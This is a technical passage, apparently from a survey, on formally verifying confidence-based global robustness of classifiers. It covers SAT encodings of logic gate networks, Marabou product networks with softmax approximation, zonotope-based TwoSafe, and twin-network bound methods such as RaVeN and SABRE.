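The eight-level example shows the same difference. For each pair of neighbours with different labels, we take the higher of the two confidences under the asymmetric property and the lower under the symmetric one. In both cases, κ* is the largest of these values over all such pairs.

| ε | Asymmetric κ* | Deciding pair | Levels above κ* | Symmetric κ* | Deciding pair | Levels above κ* |
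|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 3 and 4 | 6 | 0.55 | 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2 and 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 and 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 2 and 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 and 5 | 4 |

(Other pairs tie with some of these. For example, the pair 3 and 5 ties with the pair 2 and 4.) At ε = 4 the asymmetric threshold is useless, while the symmetric one still covers half the levels.

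The symmetric κ* at ε = 4 equals the asymmetric κ* at ε = 2. It cannot be higher because, by the midpoint argument for classifiers that abstain, asymmetric robustness at half the budget implies symmetric robustness at the full budget with the same threshold, as long as some valid input lies within half the budget of both inputs being compared.

Athavale and colleagues defend the weaker property with the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. It labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. If the user rejects every answer below 80%, for instance by passing it to a person, nobody acts on the wrong label. When answers with confidence at or below κ are rejected, the symmetric property is the same as Leino and colleagues' condition for classifiers that abstain, with ⊥ standing for each rejected answer.

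A tool can also sometimes prove the weaker property when it cannot prove the stronger one. On a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, the 2026 paper's tool proved the symmetric property at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9 but ran out of time on the asymmetric one, which may still hold. At κ = 0.6, the tool found a pair that violates the symmetric property. That pair also violates the asymmetric property, although the tool ran out of memory when checking that property directly.

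The defence fails when a system acts on every output. Suppose a mail filter labels an attachment malicious with confidence 0.97, and a slightly altered copy benign with confidence 0.55. If the filter delivers everything labelled benign, the altered copy gets through. The symmetric property allows this change of label at any κ of 0.55 or more, while the asymmetric property rules it out at any κ below 0.97. Chen and colleagues' property is also strict about the second input, because an attacker needs only a benign label, whatever its confidence.

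A review process must also use a cut-off at least as high as the certified κ. If the certificate is for κ = 0.8 but the user rejects only answers below 0.6, an answer with confidence 0.7 is used without the protection of the symmetric property. Neither version of the property limits how far the confidence can drop. Even under the asymmetric version, a small change to an input can lower the confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, so an attacker may still be able to overload the reviewers with low-confidence cases.

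### What the certificate does not promise

Like local robustness, both properties concern the stability of predictions, not their correctness. Swapping A and B throughout the eight-level example would make every correct answer wrong but leave every threshold in the table unchanged.

A certificate also does not show that the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Athavale and colleagues treat calibration as a separate problem with its own methods and error measures, but it still affects how to read κ*. In the network with scores x and 0, the asymmetric κ* at ε = 1.5 is about 0.82. Doubling both scores raises it to about 0.95, although the guarantee still covers the same inputs, those more than 1.5 from zero, and their labels are unchanged.

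The property does not guarantee that inputs with confidence at or below κ keep their labels under a small change. Some are still indirectly protected because they are near confident inputs. In the eight-level example with ε = 2 and κ = 0.70, level 3 must have the same label as level 1, because level 1 is confident and two steps away. But moving one step from level 3 to level 4 can change the label.

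The property also covers more inputs than most users need. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that theirs applies to every possible input, including meaningless noise, because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on verifying tree-based classifiers, calls Chen and colleagues' properties sound but overly conservative, because they ignore the data distribution. A confident mistake on noise can raise κ* and so exclude from the guarantee realistic inputs that have no violating neighbour. A violating pair therefore disproves the global property, but the classifier may never receive either input in practice.

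## An exact encoding for logic gate networks

A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so to use one on an ordinary neural network, a verifier must first convert the network's weighted sums into Boolean logic. A logic gate network needs little conversion because, once trained, it is already a Boolean circuit. Kresse and colleagues use this to express confidence-based global robustness as a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some pair of inputs violates the property.

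### How training produces a circuit

The training method comes from *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022). Each neuron is a gate that takes two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Each gate takes its inputs from two bits in the previous layer, which are chosen at random before training and never change. The network has no weights, so training only chooses which of the 16 functions each gate computes.

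Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, while a gate's type and its output are both discrete. Petersen and colleagues make both continuous during training. They let each signal be a number between 0 and 1, treat it as the probability that a bit is on, and replace each gate by its expected output for independent inputs. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each neuron also has 16 trainable parameters, which a softmax turns into probabilities for the 16 gates. With pᵢ for the probability of gate i and gᵢ for its continuous version, the neuron outputs

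p₀g₀(a, b) + p₁g₁(a, b) + … + p₁₅g₁₅(a, b).

Suppose the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, and the neuron's probabilities are 0.7 for AND, 0.2 for OR and 0.1 for XOR. The three gates output 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74, so the neuron outputs 0.7 · 0.18 + 0.2 · 0.92 + 0.1 · 0.74, or about 0.38. After training, the program keeps only the most probable gate, here AND, and the network works with bits again. On the bits 1 and 0, this neuron outputs 0.

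The final circuit can therefore behave differently from the network that gradient descent optimised. Petersen and colleagues observed that most neurons settle on one gate during training, and on handwritten digits the conversion changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The difference doesn't affect a certificate, because the verifier checks the final circuit, which is also what the user runs.

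The last layer has many output gates per class, because a single bit per class would often leave several classes tied. With n output gates and k classes, each class gets n/k gates, and its score is the number of those gates that are on. For example, 1,000 output gates and ten classes give scores from 0 to 100. During training, Petersen and colleagues divide the scores by a constant and apply a softmax to compute the error, but the final classifier picks the class with the highest score.

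### From gates to clauses

SAT solvers usually take their input as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of variables, some of them negated, joined by OR, and the solver must make every clause true at once. To encode a gate, we give its output a variable y and write clauses that force y to have the right value. For y = a AND b, three clauses are enough:

(¬y ∨ a), (¬y ∨ b), (y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

The first two clauses allow y to be true only if both inputs are true, and the third requires y to be true if they are. Any gate can be encoded in at most four clauses.

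| Kind of gate | How many of the 16 | Example | Continuous version | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Depends on one input | 4 | NOT a | 1 − a | 2 |
| AND or OR, with or without negations | 8 | a AND b | ab | 3 |
| XOR or its negation | 2 | a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 4 |

This is Tseitin's transformation, a standard way of turning circuits into clauses. The number of clauses it produces is at most proportional to the number of gates, as Goyal and Dutta (2026) note in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*.

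*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already given an exact SAT encoding for binarised neural networks, which keep weights but restrict them, and the neurons' outputs, to two values. Izza and Marques-Silva ran their global queries on such networks with 4,804 to 6,244 neurons, though without a confidence condition. Binarised networks are difficult to encode because each neuron's output depends on whether enough of its inputs have the right value, and a neuron may have hundreds of inputs. Yang, Tan and colleagues noted in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) that a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses. A logic gate network requires this kind of counting only once, at the output.

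### The query step by step

The full query looks for two inputs x and x′ that meet all of these conditions:

1. One copy of the circuit computes the output bits for x, and a second copy computes those for x′.
2. Both inputs are well formed.
3. Every numerical feature differs by at most ε levels.
4. Every categorical feature is the same in both.
5. The two inputs get different labels.
6. The confidence on x is above κ.

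The two copies have the same gates and wiring but separate variables, as self-composition requires. The clauses below are a simple way to write the remaining conditions.

A numerical feature with five thermometer bits is written as x₁ to x₅ in the first input and x′₁ to x′₅ in the second. In a well-formed code, a bit can be on only if the one before it is on. Four clauses of the form (¬xᵢ₊₁ ∨ xᵢ) enforce this. For a one-hot feature, one clause requires at least one bit to be on, and a clause for each pair of bits forbids both from being on. These conditions exclude almost all bit strings. In Adult, three numerical features with 20 bits each have 2⁶⁰ possible strings, about 10¹⁸, but only 21³ = 9,261 of them are well formed.

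For the budget, bit i of a thermometer code is on exactly when the level is at least i. The levels therefore differ by at most ε if and only if, for every i from 1 to 5 − ε,

xᵢ₊ε implies x′ᵢ, and x′ᵢ₊ε implies xᵢ.

The first condition requires that if x has reached level i + ε, then x′ has reached level i. The second requires the same with the inputs swapped.

At ε = 1, levels 3 and 4, with codes 11100 and 11110, should pass. The highest bit on in the second code is the fourth, so the first code needs its third bit on, and it is. The other implications also hold. Levels 2 and 4, with codes 11000 and 11110, should fail. The fourth bit of the second code is on but the third bit of the first code is off, so the implication from x′₄ to x₃ is false and the solver must reject the pair. At ε = 2, x′₄ requires only x₂, which is on, and the constraint accepts the same pair.

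Each implication is one clause, so a feature with 20 bits needs 38 clauses at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 5. In this form, a larger budget replaces the constraints with fewer, weaker ones and leaves the two circuits unchanged, so the formula does not grow.

For categorical features, we can require each bit to be equal in both inputs, or use the same variables in both copies. In a fairness query, the sensitive attribute must differ instead.

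### Counting with sorting networks

Labels and confidence depend on how many output bits are on, but clauses cannot express a count directly. To count the bits, Kresse and colleagues use sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparators. A comparator takes two bits and puts the larger one first. The larger bit is the OR of the two and the smaller is their AND, so each comparator adds two gates, which take six clauses in total.

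Five comparators can sort four bits by acting on positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Starting from 0101, the first comparator gives 1001 and the second gives 1010. The next two change nothing, and the last gives 1100. The order of the comparators does not depend on the bits, so the same five can sort any four bits.

The sorted string is a thermometer code for the score: its k-th bit is on exactly when at least k of the class's output bits are on. Class A therefore scores at least as high as class B if, for every k, B's k-th sorted bit implies A's. The formula must break ties by the same rule as the real classifier, such as choosing the class that comes first in the list, or the certificate applies to a slightly different model.

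For each class c, the encoding has one variable for "x gets class c" and another for "x′ gets class c", and a clause that prevents both from being true. The labels of x and x′ must therefore differ.

The confidence condition needs two counts. One is the highest class score, whose thermometer code is the bitwise OR of the codes for all classes. (For scores 3 and 2, 11100 OR 11000 is 11100.) The other is the total number of output bits that are on, which another sorting network can count. The confidence is the first divided by the second, so the condition is

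highest score > κ · total.

Clauses can require confidence above κ without division. For every whole number m from 0 up to the largest possible score, they require the total to be below m/κ if the highest score is at most m. At κ = 0.75 and m = 6, the total must be below 8. Scores of 6 and 1 pass, with a confidence of about 0.86, but scores of 6 and 2 fail because their confidence is exactly 0.75. At m = 0, the total would have to be below zero, which is impossible, so an input with no active output bits, whose confidence would be zero divided by zero, never counts as confident. Changing κ changes only these clauses, which is convenient when searching for the lowest safe threshold.

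Counting the output bits can take more clauses than encoding the gates. Two copies of a hypothetical network with three layers of 256 gates contain 1,536 gates, which need at most 6,144 clauses. The network has two classes, each with 128 output bits. Batcher's odd-even merge sort, a standard sorting network, uses 1,471 comparators to sort 128 bits. Sorting both classes in both copies, then merging the two sorted lists for x to get the total, takes 6,781 comparators. These need 40,686 clauses, more than six times as many as the gates, though the number of clauses is a poor guide to solving time.

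### Why no softmax approximation is necessary

Softmax uses exponentials, which clauses cannot express directly and verifiers based on linear constraints cannot handle exactly. For ordinary neural networks, Athavale and colleagues therefore replaced softmax in 2024 with a piecewise-linear function and had to adjust κ for the error. A logic gate network doesn't need softmax to pick a label, and Kresse and colleagues define confidence as a ratio of two counts, so they can encode both the label and the confidence exactly.

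Softmax probability would also work in principle. The scores are whole numbers with a known maximum, so one could list the finitely many score combinations whose softmax probability exceeds κ. This is easy with two classes because the softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. With five or ten classes the list could become very long, while the ratio still needs only two counts. The advantage therefore depends on both the integer scores and a suitable confidence measure.

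### Why UNSAT is a proof

For any violating pair, we can run both copies of the circuit and set each gate variable to its gate's output. This satisfies all the clauses, so every violating pair gives a solution to the formula. If the formula has no solution, then no violating pair exists. Conversely, once the input bits are set, the clauses allow only one value for each gate variable. Any solution therefore describes two real runs of the classifier, and its input bits are a violating pair.

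This argument covers every well-formed input, including combinations of features that never appear in the data. The circuit involves no rounding, and the confidence condition is also exact if the program computes m/κ without rounding, for example by storing 0.75 as 3/4.

The solver could still have a bug that makes it wrongly answer UNSAT, so modern SAT solvers can write out a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. Yang and colleagues built such a system for binarised networks, with a solver that handles each neuron's count directly instead of splitting it into clauses. It produced checked proofs for 99% of the UNSAT queries in their benchmark, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. While building it, they found and fixed a bug in the solver code that tracks which constraints to revisit after a variable gets a value.

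A checked proof shows that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the right classifier. If the translation program added a constraint that excluded some valid inputs, the solver could correctly report UNSAT even though a violating pair existed. Testing the translation on inputs with known outputs would catch many such errors.

An exact encoding can still take a very long time to solve, even when the formula is small. Goyal and Dutta prove that deciding whether a binarised network can produce a given output is NP-complete. The same is true of logic gate networks in general, because any SAT formula can be written as a circuit of two-input gates.

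### Datasets, models and accuracy

Kresse and colleagues tested the encoding on five tabular datasets with 7 to 16 features, among them Adult, COMPAS and a new variant with five classes. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so each copy had at most 900 gates. They trained with five random seeds. The seed matters more than in most networks because it also determines the wiring, so different seeds give different circuits even with the same layer sizes. They used Kissat, a SAT solver with no special support for neural networks.

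The effect of a confidence threshold depends on the number of classes. The winning class has at least an equal share of the active bits, so confidence is at least 0.5 with two classes but can be as low as 0.2 with five. A threshold of 0.4 therefore excludes no inputs with two classes but may exclude many with five.

Kresse and colleagues judge the predictive performance of their networks to be strong. Results from other groups give some context for Adult. In 2024, *Truth Table Net*, by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, listed an accuracy of 84.8% for a logic gate network with 1,280 gates. The ordinary networks that Athavale and colleagues verified, with up to 50 neurons, reached 77%. Always predicting the lower income would be almost as accurate as those ordinary networks, since about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. The groups prepared the data differently, so the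 comparison is rough, but it suggests that a logic gate network need not be less accurate than the small networks that earlier global verifiers could handle.

### Could one simply list all the inputs?

With so few features, it may be possible to run the classifier on every valid input and compare neighbours directly. For Adult, if each of the three numerical features has 21 levels and the four categorical features together have C combinations, there are 21³ · C = 9,261 · C valid inputs. Kresse and colleagues do not report this baseline.

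Running the circuit on that many inputs would be fast. Petersen and colleagues estimate that one processor core can evaluate about 250 gates per clock cycle, because a single instruction handles the same gate for 64 inputs at once. At 3 GHz, a network with 900 gates could process roughly 800 million inputs per second, excluding the time to count output bits and store results. At that rate, the roughly 93 million inputs for Adult with C = 10,000 would take around a tenth of a second.

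Checking the neighbours takes longer, but both inputs in a pair must have the same categories, so each combination of categories can be checked separately as a grid of 9,261 inputs. Across all C = 10,000 combinations, there are about 2.3 billion ordered pairs at ε = 1 and 81 billion at ε = 5. A computer could check these pairs directly, and a program that combined the neighbours one feature at a time would need far fewer comparisons.

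Listing the inputs and their neighbours also finds the lowest safe threshold in one pass, without trying different values of κ. The same pass can count the violating pairs, whereas a SAT query returns at most one.

Listing every combination becomes impractical as the number of features or values per feature grows. Sixteen features with five values each have about 153 billion combinations, which would take around three minutes at the same rate. With ten values each, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and the same computer would need more than four months. Whether listing would be faster than Kissat therefore depends on the dataset. It could well be for the smallest datasets, and without a comparison the experiments cannot show that a solver was necessary for them.

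Other methods combine listing inputs with symbolic reasoning. Benamira and colleagues build networks from small filters that each take at most 16 bits. They list all of a filter's possible inputs (at most 65,536), write the resulting truth table as clauses, and give the clauses for the whole network to a general SAT solver. On handwritten digits, 95.1% of test images were correctly classified and had a local robustness certificate when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and 66.2% when it could change by up to 0.3.

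*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts binarised networks into decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one input bit at a time and merge identical cases. It then uses the diagram to count exactly how many inputs in a chosen region get the wrong label, without checking each one. It handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 input bits, where listing every input would be impossible.

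### Larger logic gate networks

Newer logic gate networks are much larger than the ones Kresse and colleagues verified. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) reuse small trees of gates across an image, much as ordinary image networks reuse filters. This raised accuracy on a standard set of small colour photographs from 62% to 86.3%. Their network has 61 million gates, almost 70,000 times as many as the largest verified network, which had three layers of 300 gates. The encoding still works in principle, since each gate needs at most four clauses. But two copies of the network would need hundreds of millions of clauses, and the results on tabular data give little evidence of whether a solver could handle a formula that large.

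One of their changes might make verification easier. They initialize each gate to pass its first input through with a probability of about 90%, and the trained networks remain biased toward such gates. A pass-through gate needs no clauses, because the next gate can use the same variable.

In other variants, training also chooses the wiring and the thresholds that turn real-valued features into bits, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes. The encoding needs only the final circuit, so it works the same way when the wiring is learned. However, with learned thresholds, the same bit flip can correspond to a different change in the features in each network, so two certificates may not be directly comparable even when ε and κ are the same.

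## Methods for networks with real-valued inputs

The methods below verify ordinary neural networks without converting them into Boolean circuits. They use the shape of the ReLU, a common function for hidden neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum y and outputs max(0, y), which is 0 if y is negative and y if y is positive. Once we fix the sign of y for every neuron, the network is linear, and we can use a linear program to check quickly whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints.

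One difficulty is the number of sign combinations, which can reach 2⁵⁰ for a network with 50 hidden neurons. Two copies of the network can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, because a neuron can be positive in one copy and negative in the other. Restricting the input to a small neighbourhood, as a local query does, usually fixes many of the signs in advance. Far fewer are fixed in a global query because both inputs range over the whole space. The softmax in the confidence condition is a second difficulty, which VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's mixed-integer verifier, avoids by using the score gap.

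### A product network in Marabou

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built the first verifier for the confidence-based property on top of Marabou, a tool for checking single runs of a network. They gave Marabou the self-composition of the network, which they call a product network. Marabou extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to constraints that contain ReLU, maximum and absolute value, and it is complete for these constraints.

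Marabou cannot encode "the two labels differ" directly, so the method uses a separate query for each label i. Each query requires class i to have the highest score in the first copy but not in the second. If every query is UNSAT, no violating pair exists.

For the confidence condition, they rewrite softmax using the sigmoid function, Sig(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With n classes and winning score zᵢ, the confidence is

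Sig(zᵢ − L), where L = ln Σⱼ≠ᵢ e^(zⱼ).

If m is the highest losing score, L lies between m and m + ln(n − 1), and it equals the upper bound when all the losing classes tie. The researchers replace L with this upper bound, which requires computing only a maximum and adding a constant. The resulting confidence is never higher than the true one.

The sigmoid is still curved, so they approximate it by 35 straight segments with an error of at most 0.005. Marabou has no "if" construct for choosing the right segment, so they use maximum and minimum instead. This works because the right segment has the highest value in the lower half of the sigmoid, which bends upwards, and the lowest value in the upper half, which bends downwards.

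### The softmax error and false counterexamples

The error from replacing L depends on how far the winner is ahead. Let a = e^(−(zᵢ − m)), which is close to 0 for a clear winner and 1 for a tie. The true confidence is at most 1/(1 + a), while the approximation gives 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). The difference is greatest at a = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

The error bound also includes twice the sigmoid error, here 0.01. With five classes, the worst case is a = 1/2, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.69 between the top two scores. The approximate confidence is then 0.33, but the true confidence could be as high as 0.67.

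To certify a threshold κ despite this error, the verifier has to run the query at κ minus the error. Every pair with true confidence above κ then still satisfies the query, so an UNSAT answer is a valid proof.

| Classes | Largest softmax error | Threshold in the query for κ = 0.9 (before subtracting 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

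The lower threshold also allows pairs that do not violate the property. Suppose that, in a five-class network, the winner is 2 points ahead of four tied rivals. The confidence is then about 0.65, which is above 0.57 but below 0.9. If a neighbour of this input has a different label, Marabou can return the pair even though it does not violate the property at κ = 0.9.

In a fairness query about ethnicity on a three-class network trained on COMPAS, the method proved the property for confidence above 0.999 and returned a counterexample for a lower threshold. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on that counterexample, the network's confidence was 0.969. The property therefore fails at every threshold below 0.969 and holds at 0.999, but its status in between is unknown.

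With ten classes the method cannot certify anything. The soundness proof requires an approximate confidence above 0.5, so κ would have to exceed 0.5 plus the error, which is more than 1. Athavale and colleagues themselves limit the method to two to five classes. (In 2026, Athavale and colleagues put the error for five classes at up to 0.40, but the 2024 formula gives 0.33.)

The method as a whole is therefore incomplete, even though Marabou is complete. An UNSAT answer certifies the property at κ. After a SAT answer, the user has to run the real network on the pair. If the actual confidence is above κ, the violation is real. If not, the pair disproves the property only at thresholds below that confidence, and whether the property holds at κ remains unknown. With two classes, softmax is exactly a sigmoid of the score difference, so only the small sigmoid error remains.

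### Why subtracting two bounds is too loose

TwoSafe, a 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, computes bounds with zonotopes instead of using a complete solver. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a sum of generators, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. For example, 0.5 + 0.5e₁ describes every number from 0 to 1. The lowest value is the centre minus the sum of the generators' absolute values, and the highest is the centre plus that sum.

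Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly and preserve dependencies between quantities. If x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5e₁, then x − y is exactly 0. If we knew only that x and y each lie between 0 and 1, we could conclude only that x − y lies between −1 and 1.

A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is also exact. If the input can have either sign, the neuron is unstable, and the zonotope has to approximate it with a sloped line and a new generator for the error. For an input y between −1 and 1, the approximation is

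ReLU(y) = 0.5y + 0.25 + 0.25e, with e between −1 and 1.

With two copies, these error terms cause trouble. Suppose that the same neuron receives y in one copy and y′ in the other, and that y and y′ differ by at most 0.1. The true outputs also differ by at most 0.1, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Subtracting the two approximations gives

0.5(y − y′) + 0.25(e − e′),

which can be as large as 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The 0.5 is there because nothing connects e with e′. It does not shrink with the budget either: if y and y′ differ by at most 0.001, the bound is still about 0.5.

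*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by computing a third zonotope for the difference. At a weighted sum, the difference is multiplied by the same weights, and the constant terms cancel. At a ReLU, the method bounds the new difference using the previous one, so a small difference at the input can stay small through many layers.

They developed the technique to compare two networks on the same input, such as a network and a smaller version with some of its weights removed. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. But they found that tracking the difference did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class, and they argue that this limit applies to differential verification in general. A small change can still switch two nearly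 tied classes, as with the score bound of Katz and colleagues, so they added a confidence condition that guarantees the top class a lead.

### Shared and separate generators

TwoSafe compares the same network on two different inputs, so the starting zonotopes have to describe all pairs within the budget. For an input feature between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂,

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃,

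x − x′ = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃.

The shared generator e₁ moves both inputs together through the range, while e₂ and e₃ each move one input separately by up to 0.05, so the difference between the inputs ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. For example, e₁ = −1, e₂ = −1 and e₃ = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1. For a feature between l and u, the shared generator has size (u − l)/2 − ε/2 and each separate one has size ε/2. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that these generators produce every valid pair and no others.

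They also explain why simpler choices fail:

- If x and x′ share all their generators, they are always equal. The tool would then miss every real perturbation and could wrongly report that the network is safe.
- If they share none, their difference can be anything from −1 to 1, ten times the budget.
- If x′ is x plus a generator of size 0.1, x′ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The tool could then return a counterexample outside the valid inputs.
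- Shrinking the shared part to keep x′ between 0 and 1 limits x to between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves out valid inputs.

### From a confidence threshold to a score gap

After the zonotopes have passed through the network, TwoSafe has to check whether they contain a violating pair. It uses a linear test from Teuber and colleagues. The two-class conversion from confidence to score gap also gives a necessary condition for more classes, because extra losing scores can only lower the confidence. If g is the winner's lead over the runner-up, confidence above a threshold τ (the paper's symbol for κ) therefore requires

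g > ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

This gap is about 2.20 for τ = 0.9 and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. For each ordered pair of different classes j and k, TwoSafe sets up a linear program in which j wins the first run by at least this gap and k wins the second. The symmetric property requires k to win by the same gap, while the asymmetric one accepts any win. The difference between the two runs must also agree with the difference zonotope. With five classes there are up to 20 such programs. If none has a solution, the zonotopes contain no violating pair.

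With more than two classes, the test by Teuber and colleagues is too permissive, but it is still much tighter than the 2024 approximation, and they prove that it is always more precise. The 2024 method subtracts the worst-case error at every threshold, even though the error is small when confidence is close to 1. To certify 0.99 for a five-class network, it therefore runs its query at about 0.66, which admits any gap above roughly 2.0 instead of 4.6.

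On a five-class network for particle physics, with ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.9, the 2024 method returned a counterexample to the asymmetric property, while TwoSafe proved that none exists. A manual check confirmed that the counterexample was false.

### Splitting without losing pairs

If a linear program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the actual network on the corresponding inputs. If these inputs produce an actual violation, the search ends. Otherwise the approximation was too loose, so TwoSafe divides the zonotopes into two smaller sets and checks each one.

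TwoSafe splits a generator rather than the input range, because splitting the range would be unsound. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and checked each half separately, we would never compare 0.49 with 0.51. If e₁ instead runs from −1 to 0 in one half and from 0 to 1 in the other, the first half covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the second covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. The overlap is as wide as the budget, so every valid pair falls entirely within at least one half. TwoSafe can also split the separate generators, and it chooses the generator with the largest estimated influence on the output.

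TwoSafe returns "safe" when it has cleared every piece and "unsafe" when it has confirmed a counterexample pair. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown", and the property may or may not hold. The method is sound but incomplete and has no dedicated search for counterexamples, so it can return "unknown" even when the network violates the property.

### How large the networks were

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks. TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for at least one threshold on each of them, always with a budget of at least 0.001.

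| Task | Inputs | Hidden ReLU neurons | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 5 |
| Recognising human activities | 561 | 500 | 6 |

The 2024 method could prove the property only on the smallest network. On the others, it returned false counterexamples or ran out of time or memory. According to the 2026 paper, earlier work had verified only networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons.

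The results for the two largest networks need qualification. For ACAS Xu, three of the five inputs were restricted to intervals less than 0.1 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1. TwoSafe also found no input in this restricted space that reached the confidence threshold. It checks only the centres of its zonotopes, so such inputs may exist, but if none do, the proofs are vacuous.

Verification of the activity network covered its full range of inputs, but the network's training penalised large weights, which is known to make verification easier. TwoSafe needed no splits for any property it proved on this network, whereas proofs of the symmetric property on ACAS Xu took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

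### Linking the two copies neuron by neuron

The remaining methods bound how much a network's scores can change, without a confidence condition. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) look for the largest change in one output over all pairs of inputs that differ by no more than the budget. A mixed-integer solver can find this change exactly by using a binary variable for the sign of each ReLU's input, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

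In the basic encoding, which goes back to Katz and colleagues, constraints connect the two copies only at the inputs and outputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu add a variable for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron. If Δy is the difference before a ReLU and Δx the difference after it, Δx always lies between 0 and Δy. When Δy can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, they enclose all the possibilities between two straight lines:

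l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

The difference variables give tighter bounds in an example network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. With a budget of 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2 in either direction. Replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds in each copy separately gives a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this change. With the difference variables, the range is −0.275 to 0.275.

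For larger networks, the method divides the problem into groups of a few layers and keeps exact constraints for only a limited number of ReLUs. In a later summary of the work, Wang and colleagues compare it with two exact methods on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, took 2 seconds for 8 neurons and 8 hours for 16. The exact mixed-integer encoding took 74 seconds for 32 neurons. Neither finished within a day for 64 neurons, which the approximate method handled in 50 seconds. Where the exact answer was available, the approximate method's bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

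The largest network tested recognised handwritten digits and had 5,824 neurons. After 3.5 hours, the method had shown that one score could change by at most 1.521 under a budget of 2/255. The largest change an attack found was 0.519, so the true maximum lies between 0.519 and 1.521.

Such a bound also implies a confidence-based guarantee, because a prediction keeps its label if its top score leads the next highest by more than twice the bound. If none of the ten scores can change by more than 1.521, the lead must exceed 3.042. Every prediction with a softmax confidence above about 0.954 has such a lead and therefore keeps its label. This threshold would probably be lower if the bounds were tighter, or if the method bounded the gap between scores directly instead of bounding each score separately.

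Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a car that estimates its distance from the vehicle ahead using camera images. Their controller stays safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14. Image changes within a budget of 2/255 can alter the estimate by at most 0.0568, and the network's own error was at most 0.0730 on the dataset. The total is 0.1298, so they conclude that the system is safe. However, the 0.0568 bound is proven for all images, while 0.0730 is only the largest error in a finite dataset.

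The method is sound but not complete. It always returns an upper bound on the true change, and the property holds if that bound is below the tolerated change. If the bound is above the tolerated change, the result is inconclusive, because the true change may still be within the tolerance.

### RaVeN and splitting on differences

According to Fukuda and colleagues, RaVeN, a verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), uses the same two lines and adds a case distinction. If a neuron's input is negative in both copies, both outputs are 0 and so is their difference. If it is positive in both, the difference passes through unchanged. If it is positive in one and negative in the other, the difference equals the positive input, with a minus sign if that input belongs to the second copy. RaVeN uses looser bounds only when the signs are uncertain. It passes through the network once and does not refine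 the result, so it is also incomplete and may raise a false alarm when its bound is too high.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, starts with RaVeN and splits the problem if the answer is inconclusive. It splits on the sign of Δy, the difference between the two copies' inputs to a neuron, whereas most tools split on the sign of a single neuron's input, which makes that ReLU linear. If Δy can range from −0.15 to 0.15, the two lines above allow Δx to be anywhere from −0.075 to 0.075 when Δy is 0, although Δx must then be 0. Once Δy is known to be positive, the bounds become 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy, which removes this error.

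To choose where to split, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. It computes this estimate from the dual of the linear program, a related problem whose value is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, so it does not have to solve a new program for each split.

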